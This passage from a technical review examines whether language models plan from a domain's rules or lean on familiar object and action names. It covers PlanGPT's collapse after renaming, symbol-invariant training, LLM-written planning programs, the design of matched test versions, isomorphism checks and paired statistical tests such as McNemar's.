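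The copy trained on symbols also scored 0% on Rover and Briefcase. This model had learned to cope with unfamiliar names, so they can't have been the obstacle. It had learned to solve problems in particular domains under almost any names, but it could not work out what to do in a new domain.

### When object names carry the map

Renaming only the objects in a planning problem is usually a mild change, but it can make a model fail if the model has learned to take information from those names. Fritzsche, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) show this in *Symmetry-Aware Transformer Training for Automated Planning* with PlanGPT, a 2024 model based on GPT-2. PlanGPT learned to plan from formal problem descriptions without earlier training on ordinary text, so it had no everyday word meanings to rely on.

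Fritzsche and colleagues ran the published PlanGPT models on their original test problems, then again with the objects renamed but the predicates and actions unchanged.

| Domain | Objects renamed | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | blocks | 99.55% | 99.36% |
| Visitall | locations | 93.80% | 0% |
| Floortile | robots | 44.73% | 0.05% |
| Floortile | tiles | 44.73% | 0% |

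In Visitall, a robot has to visit every cell of a grid. The problem lists which cells are connected, but cell names such as "loc-x1-y2" also give the coordinates. PlanGPT had evidently learned to infer the grid's layout from the names and made little use of the list of connections. After the renaming, the problem still contained all the information needed for a plan.

PlanGPT's training explains why Blocksworld was different. Its developers gave blocks random names during training, so a block's name gave no information about its position, but they kept the real coordinates for locations. PlanGPT accepts only names from a fixed list, so the new location names were presumably the coordinates of other cells. If so, the renamed map was misleading rather than just unlabelled, much like a deceptive disguise.

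The high original score in Visitall may also come partly from memorization. Of the 6,231 test problems, 1,931 were identical to training problems, and all but one of the 2,419 distinct start states had appeared in training. The Floortile results are less certain, because Fritzsche and colleagues could not reproduce the 94.4% that PlanGPT's developers had reported and suspect that the developers published the wrong version of the model. Fritzsche and colleagues also tried only one random renaming of each kind, though an unlucky choice is unlikely to explain a fall from 93.80% to zero.

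### Training a model to ignore object names

A model trained on random names learns to ignore them only if it sees enough examples. If a problem has k objects and the model's vocabulary has v object names, there are v!/(v − k)! ways to assign the names. Eight objects and eight names already give 40,320 versions of one problem. The facts can also come in any order. The three-block problem with C on A has six facts in its start state and one in its goal, so even with only three block names there are 3! × 6! = 4,320 ways to write it. A model that learns from text alone has to learn that all of these have the same plan.

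Fritzsche and colleagues designed a model for which the order of the facts makes no difference. It turns each fact into a single unit and receives no information about where that unit came in the list. To make it indifferent to object names as well, they changed what the training rewards:

1. They make two copies of a training problem and its plan, and give the objects different random names in each.
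2. They run both copies through the network.
3. They penalise wrong predictions, as in ordinary training.
4. They also penalise any difference between the two copies in the network's attention scores, which control how much each part of the input affects the processing of every other part.
5. They add a penalty for differences in a portion of the numbers that represent each fact or word inside the network.

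Training minimises the sum of the three penalties, L = L_pred + L_att + L_hid. Only some of the internal numbers have to match, so the model can use the rest to keep track of the actual names, which it still needs to write the plan.

The researchers trained a separate model for each of four domains and tested it on larger problems than those in training. For comparison, they retrained PlanGPT with random names for every object. In some tests, a program blocked impossible actions. In others, it also updated the state after each action and had the model plan again from the new state. The table shows the percentage of larger problems solved with whichever aid worked best in each domain.

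| Domain | Size in training | Size in test | PlanGPT | New model | New model without the matching penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 4–7 blocks | 9–17 | 0 | 13 | 15 |
| Gripper | 2–8 balls | 12–42 | 0 | 79 | 85 |
| Visitall | 1–16 cells | 24–121 | 2 | 64 | 47 |
| Logistics | 1–5 goals | 7–15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The new model did far better than PlanGPT in Gripper and Visitall with about a seventh as many parameters. The last column shows that most of the improvement came from the network's design, not from the penalties that teach it to ignore names. The penalties seem to have helped in Visitall, where names had caused the trouble, but scores there also varied considerably between training runs. Without the aids, the new model solved 7% of the larger Blocksworld problems and none in the other domains.

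The matching penalties made a clearer difference to a second model, which estimates how far a state is from the goal and picks the action that seems to lead closest to the goal. They raised its score from 4% to 42% on larger Visitall problems, and from zero to 100% on Blocksworld problems of about the size used in training. Across all the experiments, training broke down in 19 runs without the penalties and in one run with them.

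This kind of training removes the dependence on object names that made PlanGPT fail, but it leaves the names of actions and predicates fixed. Each model also covers only one domain. It has learned that domain's rules in a form that works for any set of objects up to a certain size, which is much narrower than a general method of planning.

### Programs written from meaningless symbols

Larger models can also write programs for whole domains, as they did in Stein and colleagues' study. GPT-4 wrote such programs in Python in *Generalized Planning in PDDL Domains with Pretrained Large Language Models* (2024). Chen, Zenn and colleagues adopted the idea in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) and found that when models had seen only meaningless symbols, the programs they wrote sometimes worked better. This result seems to contradict the fine-tuning studies.

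Chen and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash for two types of program. A policy takes the current state and selects the next action from the possible ones. A value function estimates the distance to the goal, and a standard search algorithm uses the estimates to find a plan. Each model wrote ten programs of each type for each domain. The researchers tried them on ten small problems, kept the program that solved the most in the least time, and tested it on 90 problems, many of them much larger. They then repeated the process after renaming every predicate, action and object with labels such as "p1", "a1" and "o1". The table shows how many of the 90 problems the chosen programs solved.

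| Domain | Policy, ordinary names | Policy, symbols | Value function, ordinary names | Value function, symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 90 | 1 | 33 | 33 |
| Childsnack | 11 | 12 | 15 | 24 |
| Ferry | 90 | 90 | 59 | 61 |
| Floortile | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Miconic | 90 | 90 | 63 | 70 |
| Rovers | 12 | 46 | 32 | 34 |
| Satellite | 90 | 6 | 60 | 48 |
| Sokoban | 0 | 0 | 32 | 30 |
| Spanner | 90 | 90 | 46 | 63 |
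| Transport | 90 | 89 | 55 | 42 |
| Total (of 900) | 563 | 424 | 397 | 406 |

Without meaningful names, the policies solved a quarter fewer problems, but the value functions did not do significantly worse. Chen and colleagues said in a talk about the paper that performance did not fall significantly, which is true only of the value functions. There is also less evidence than the totals suggest, because one program produced all 90 results in each cell. A single good or bad program can therefore move the total by 90.

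The apparent gains from symbols may also reflect a change in which model wrote the program. With symbols, there were four gains of three problems or more: the value functions for Childsnack, Miconic and Spanner, and the policy for Rovers. In all four cases, different models wrote the two chosen programs. For Spanner, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the value function with ordinary names, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote the one with symbols. In the nine of twenty comparisons where the same model wrote both programs, no gain exceeded two problems, and Satellite showed large losses for both types of program. The collapse in Blocksworld may have the same explanation, since the model changed from Gemini 2.5 Flash to the older Gemini 2.0 Flash.

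Random actions could also explain the Rovers result. When a policy chooses an impossible action, Chen and colleagues' system replaces it with a random possible one, so a poor policy can sometimes reach the goal by chance. The policy written from symbols solved more Rovers problems than the other policy, but its plans were much longer.

The policies for Ferry, Miconic and Spanner are stronger evidence because they solved every test problem in both vocabularies. For Ferry, the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote both policies. A program that solves 90 problems of very different sizes must contain a method that works across the domain. But in Stein and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's programs for the ferry domain almost always failed with numbered names. GPT-4o is an older model, and its programs had to produce the whole plan without a list of possible actions to choose from.

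A model may also handle meaningless symbols better when it writes a program than when it writes a plan. It has to interpret "p1" and "a1" only while it writes the code, and the computer then applies them without error however long the plan gets. A model that writes the plan itself can confuse two symbols at any step. But all ten of Chen and colleagues' domains are public competition domains, so a model could have recognised one such as Ferry and written down a method it already knew. The fine-tuned models could not do this for domains missing from their training.

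## How to build and read a fair comparison of versions

Researchers can't choose what a finished model such as GPT-5 or Gemini has learned, as they can when they train a small model, so they can only choose how to test it. Most tests so far have compared versions that differed in more than their wording. In a better design, researchers would first work out which scores to expect under each explanation, then give one model the same instances in five versions.

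### The same instances in five versions

The test could go as follows.

1. Generate new instances of medium difficulty. If the model would solve nearly all of them in any wording, or almost none, no gap can appear.
2. Write each instance in the original wording, as an analogue, in a random disguise and in a deceptive disguise. These four versions are isomorphic.
3. Write an altered version that keeps the original words but changes one rule, so that the usual method stops working.
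4. Give the model each version of each instance in a separate conversation, so that it can't carry a plan over from one to the next.
5. Check every plan with a program, and record the result for each instance as well as the totals.

The altered version needs the most care, because it should make the familiar method fail without making the problem harder. For example, in the instance where C is on A and the goal is to have A on B, we can add a fourth block, D, on the table. There are then two shortest plans, each with four steps, because the hand can move C either to the table or onto D before it stacks A on B. We can then give put-down an extra precondition, that the table has room. If the start state doesn't include this fact and no action makes it true, the hand can never put a block on the table. The plan that moves C onto D still works and still takes four steps. But a model that starts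 by clearing everything onto the table, as the usual method for Blocksworld requires, will fail at its second step. A symbolic planner can confirm that the shortest plan is the same length as before.

The table shows what to expect if one explanation accounted for all of a model's scores. The last column marks the patterns that two explanations share.

| Explanation | Original | Analogue | Random disguise | Deceptive disguise | Altered version | Shared pattern |
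|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word retrieval: the model recalls plans that go with familiar words | High | Low | Low | Low | Low, often repeating the old plan | Low on both disguises, as with a reading burden |
| Reading burden: the model plans from the rules but misreads strange wording | High | High | Low | Low | High | Low on both disguises, as with word retrieval |
| Rule-based planning: the model plans from the rules in any wording | High | High | High | High | High | High on all four isomorphic versions, as with recognition |
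| Recognition: the model identifies the familiar problem and applies its usual method | High | High | High | High | Low, often using the old method | High on all four isomorphic versions, as with rule-based planning |

PlanBench has only the original and the two disguises, so a low score on a disguise could mean that the model relies on familiar words to retrieve a plan or that it finds the disguised text hard to read. An analogue helps separate these explanations because its words are new but easy to read. If a model does well on all four isomorphic versions, only the altered version can show whether it followed the rules or recognised Blocksworld.

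A model may score low on the altered version only because the word "block" triggers a habit, and it may still plan from the rules when it sees random strings. Researchers could test this by writing the altered version in random strings too. If the model still tries to put every block on the table, it has probably recognised the problem from its structure. If it fails only in the familiar wording, the words triggered the habit.

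A model that has read many shunting puzzles could retrieve a plan for the railway yard as easily as one for blocks, so the analogue should use a setting that is unlikely to have appeared in a puzzle. Most real models will also show a mixture of patterns. o1-preview, for example, had an intermediate score on the deceptively disguised problems, solving about half of them. The differences between versions are therefore more informative than any single score.

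### Controls on the wording, the readers and the marking

Each version needs several sets of names. DeepSeek-R1 solved 56% of Obadinma and Zhu's Blocksworld problems with one kind of unrelated name and 33% with another, so a test with a single set mostly measures the effect of those names. Researchers could draw five or more sets of random names for each disguise, use synonyms such as "crate" and "lift" for the original, and write two or three settings for the analogue. Some of the random names should be short and easy to tell apart, so that researchers can test the effect of losing meaning separately from the effect of long or confusing names.

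The prompts should also match in grammar and length. "Block A is clear", "wagon A is outermost" and "object A is awake" all have a subject and a verb, unlike PlanBench's "province object a". Length is harder to match, because a language model splits a random string into many more pieces than a common word. Researchers can choose shorter strings or add neutral text to the other prompts. Every version should state every condition and effect, including those that PlanBench's English text of Blocksworld leaves to common sense.

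A separate test can show whether the model understood the symbols. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) uses one for tasks with changed assumptions, such as arithmetic in base 9. Before blaming a model's arithmetic, the researchers ask it a much simpler question whose answer would be different under the usual assumption, such as which number comes after 18. The answer is 20 in base 9 but 19 in base 10, so the model's response shows which base it is using.

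For a planning task, the test could describe a state and one action, then ask whether the action is possible and which facts hold afterwards. In the altered version, it could ask whether the hand may put down block C when the table has no room. The share of single steps that a model gets right in each wording can be used to estimate how much misreading could lower its score on whole plans. If the gap between the two versions is much larger than that estimate, it would need another explanation. Reading could still be involved, since Obadinma and Zhu found that models could decode names separately but failed when they had to decode and plan at once.

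Testing people would show how hard the versions are to read. Each person should see only one version, because practice on one can help with another, and everyone should have pen and paper. In the study by Valmeekam and colleagues, 78% of people solved an ordinary Blocksworld instance. Groups of about 45 would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 50%. The researchers should also record times, since people may solve a disguised problem just as often but much more slowly.

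Plans should be marked the same way for every version. A short program can translate each plan back into the original names, and VAL can then check the result against the original files. Debnath and colleagues fail any plan that uses an original name. Marking the plans both by this rule and with original names accepted would show how many failed only because they used those names.

### Checking that two versions match

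A disguise is easy to check because researchers only have to confirm that no two old names share a new one and that reversing the replacement restores the original files. An analogue has newly written rules, so a program has to compare them with the old ones. If the writer supplies a list of which new terms correspond to which old ones, the program can translate each action and check in almost no time whether its preconditions and effects match the original's.

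Without such a list, the program has to find the correspondence itself. Even the three-block instance has 16 facts, which can be paired off in about 21 trillion ways. Lequen and colleagues prove that deciding whether two planning tasks are isomorphic is "GI-complete", which means that it is essentially as hard as deciding whether two graphs have the same structure. The proof has two parts:

- To show that the planning question is at least as hard, they turn any graph with arrows into a planning task about an agent that moves between its points. Each point becomes a fact and each arrow becomes an action, so two graphs match exactly when their tasks do.
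- To show that it is no harder, they turn any planning task into a network of facts and actions, with links for the preconditions and effects. Two tasks match exactly when their networks do.

No known method can always determine in polynomial time whether two graphs have the same structure, though one comes fairly close, running in quasi-polynomial time. This is no obstacle for small planning tasks, where existing graph-matching software can look for the correspondence. The problem becomes harder if one version has facts or actions that the other lacks. Lequen and colleagues show that finding one task inside a larger one is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. Finding such a match would not make the comparison fair, because the extra actions may allow shorter plans.

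Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, provide a ready-made check for individual instances. They wanted to know whether language models can turn an English description into the right PDDL problem file, so they needed a way to compare two files that might describe the same problem differently. Their program works like this:

1. It draws one graph for the start state and one for the goal. Each object and each fact is a point, and labelled lines connect a fact to its objects.
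2. It adds to the goal any facts that must be true whenever the goal is reached.
3. It joins the two graphs for each file and looks for a one-to-one match between the files.

The second step matters because a goal can leave out facts that it implies. With three blocks, the goal "A on B and B on C" already implies that C is on the table, A is clear and the hand is empty. A file that lists these facts describes the same problem as one that doesn't. The two files would count as different under the strict definition of Lequen and colleagues, because their goals contain different numbers of facts.

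The check covers only Blocksworld, Gripper and a simplified Floortile. Zuo and colleagues assume that both files use the same domain file, so researchers have to translate a disguise or an analogue back into the original names first, and the program will not detect a mistake in the rules. The program also has a setting that treats the objects in the goal as interchangeable. This suits a request for "a tower of three blocks" but would wrongly accept a version with the goal blocks swapped, so researchers should leave it off when comparing versions.

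A planner can solve a new version that describes the wrong problem, so confirming that the version is solvable isn't enough. In tests by Zuo and colleagues, 94.4% of the problem files that GPT-4o wrote were solvable, but only 24.8% described the right problem. A language model used to write analogues will probably make similar mistakes.

*D-VAL* (Shrinah, Long and Eder, 2021) presents another program, which compares the rules themselves. The researchers tested it on McDermott's Mystery domain and the transport domain behind it. They first had to tidy the files, for example by splitting "craves" into one predicate for vehicles and another for cargo. The program then found the correspondence without help, matching "load" with "overcome", "move" with "feast" and "unload" with "succumb". The structure of the rules was therefore enough to identify the hidden domain, and it must also be enough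 for a language model that recognises a problem disguised with random strings.

However, D-VAL's standard is looser than isomorphism. Shrinah and colleagues call two domains functionally equivalent if the same problems can be solved in both, even by different plans. Blocksworld remains functionally equivalent to the original if we add a single action that picks up a block and stacks it, but the shortest plan for the three-block instance drops from four steps to three. Researchers would therefore also need to compare the lengths of the shortest plans.

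A quicker but less complete check is to run plans from each version in the other. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues, 2026) does this with VAL to judge domains written by language models. Its score averages the share of original plans that work under the new rules and the share of new plans that work under the original rules. Keeping the two shares separate helps to locate a mistake. Suppose the writer of the railway yard forgets to require that the engine be free before it hauls out a wagon. Every Blocksworld plan still works in the yard, but the yard now also allows a three-step plan in which the engine draws C off A, hauls out A with C still in tow, and pushes A up to B. That plan fails in Blocksworld, so the second share falls, which shows that the yard's rules are too permissive. However, a sample of plans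 can miss an error that affects only instances outside the sample.

All these programs compare formal files, but the model may read an English prompt. Someone who hasn't seen the files could write the rules in PDDL from the English text, and a program could then compare the result with the original. This would probably have caught the wrong definition of "province" in the prompt that Huang and colleagues printed.

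### What a fall from 27 successes to 16 shows

The analysis matters as much as the design. In the partial-renaming experiment by Debnath and colleagues, Qwen 2.5-72B solved 27 of 40 instances with the original names and 16 of the same 40 with every predicate and action renamed. The 95% confidence intervals are 52.0% to 79.9% with the original names and 26.3% to 55.4% with the new ones. They overlap slightly, which might suggest that the fall was due to chance.

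Because the instances are the same, the right question is how many of them changed. Call an instance "lost" if the model solved only the original, and "gained" if it solved only the renamed version. Instances with the same result in both versions provide no evidence of a difference. If renaming made no difference overall, each changed instance would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a coin. An exact test, known as McNemar's, calculates how surprising the imbalance would then be. With L lost and G gained, where L is larger, the two-sided probability is

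p = 2 × [C(L+G, 0) + C(L+G, 1) + … + C(L+G, G)] / 2^(L+G),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

Debnath and colleagues report the totals but not the changes in individual instances. The difference between L and G must be 11, but several combinations are possible:

| Lost | Gained | Solved in both | Solved in neither | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 16 | 13 | 0.001 |
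| 16 | 5 | 11 | 8 | 0.027 |
| 18 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 0.043 |
| 19 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 0.052 |
| 24 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0.10 |

In the top row, the p-value is 2/2¹¹, since all eleven changes went the same way. In the bottom row, 37 of the 40 results changed, and a split of 24 to 13 would not be very unusual for 37 coin tosses. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the result is significant if the model gained seven instances or fewer.

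It probably did. If the instances it solved with the new names were unrelated to those it solved before, it should have gained about five. Easy instances tend to be easy in both versions, which would make the number even smaller. But this is a guess, and a short table of results could have supplied the actual data.

Each confidence interval depends on only one version's total, so the two intervals are the same in every row even though the evidence ranges from strong to weak. Checking whether the intervals overlap would be a poor test even if the two versions had used different instances. Two scores are unlikely to both be wrong by a large amount in opposite directions, so their difference is less uncertain than the combined width of the intervals suggests. An ordinary test for unpaired scores gives a p of about 0.01 here, although the intervals overlap.

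Elsewhere in their paper, Debnath and colleagues avoid relying on overlapping intervals to compare ways of predicting difficulty, because the methods were tested on the same instances. They did not apply a paired test to the renaming result.

Other fields already handle this well. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a study of a Yiddish language model, uses the exact form of McNemar's test and explains that pairing allows for differences in difficulty between items. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives confidence intervals for single scores but compares scores with an approximate form of the test, (|L − G| − 1)²/(L + G), and its raw scores for every item are public. The approximation works well when many items change. With 11 lost and none gained, it would give a p-value of 0.003 instead of 0.001, so the exact form is better for small studies.

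A model can solve more tasks in a domain when they are disguised. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 Transport tasks with random strings and 30 with ordinary names, although it solved 14 fewer tasks overall with random strings. The totals for each domain imply that it lost at least 18 tasks and gained at least 4 under the disguise. If those were the exact counts, p would be about 0.004. If it lost 29 and gained 15, the overall fall would be the same but p would be about 0.05. Even with 360 tasks, the p-value can't be calculated without the results for each task.

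Researchers can calculate in advance how many instances they need. If they expect a model to lose 15% of the instances and gain 5%, a net fall of 10 percentage points, they would need about 155 instances for an 80% chance of a significant result. With 40 instances, they would usually fail to detect the fall.

With five versions, several vocabularies and several models, the number of comparisons grows quickly, and about one in twenty will look significant by chance even if nothing differs. In *A Peek into Token Bias*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) adjust the significance threshold to limit the share of false alarms among their significant results. They tested nine models on matched pairs of logic problems. In one experiment, all the models did worse when only the name in the solved example was changed, from "Linda", who appears in a famous probability problem, to "Bob".

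Jiang and colleagues treat a significant difference as evidence that a model relies on superficial patterns instead of reasoning. That seems fair when "Linda" is replaced with "Bob", which is just as easy to read, but it would not be fair when "stack" is replaced with a string of random letters, which a model that reasons could still misread. The test can show that wording matters, but finding out why requires the analogue, the altered version and the comprehension questions.

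If a model plans from the rules, two versions of a problem should be equally easy for it. To test this, researchers need a confidence interval for the difference, because a non-significant result doesn't show that the versions are equally easy. If a model solved 12 of 200 instances only in the first version and 12 others only in the second, the interval would run from about 5 percentage points worse on the second version to 5 better, which rules out a large effect. With 40 instances, and 5 solved only in each version, it would run from about 15 points worse to 15 better, so a substantial effect could easily have gone unnoticed.
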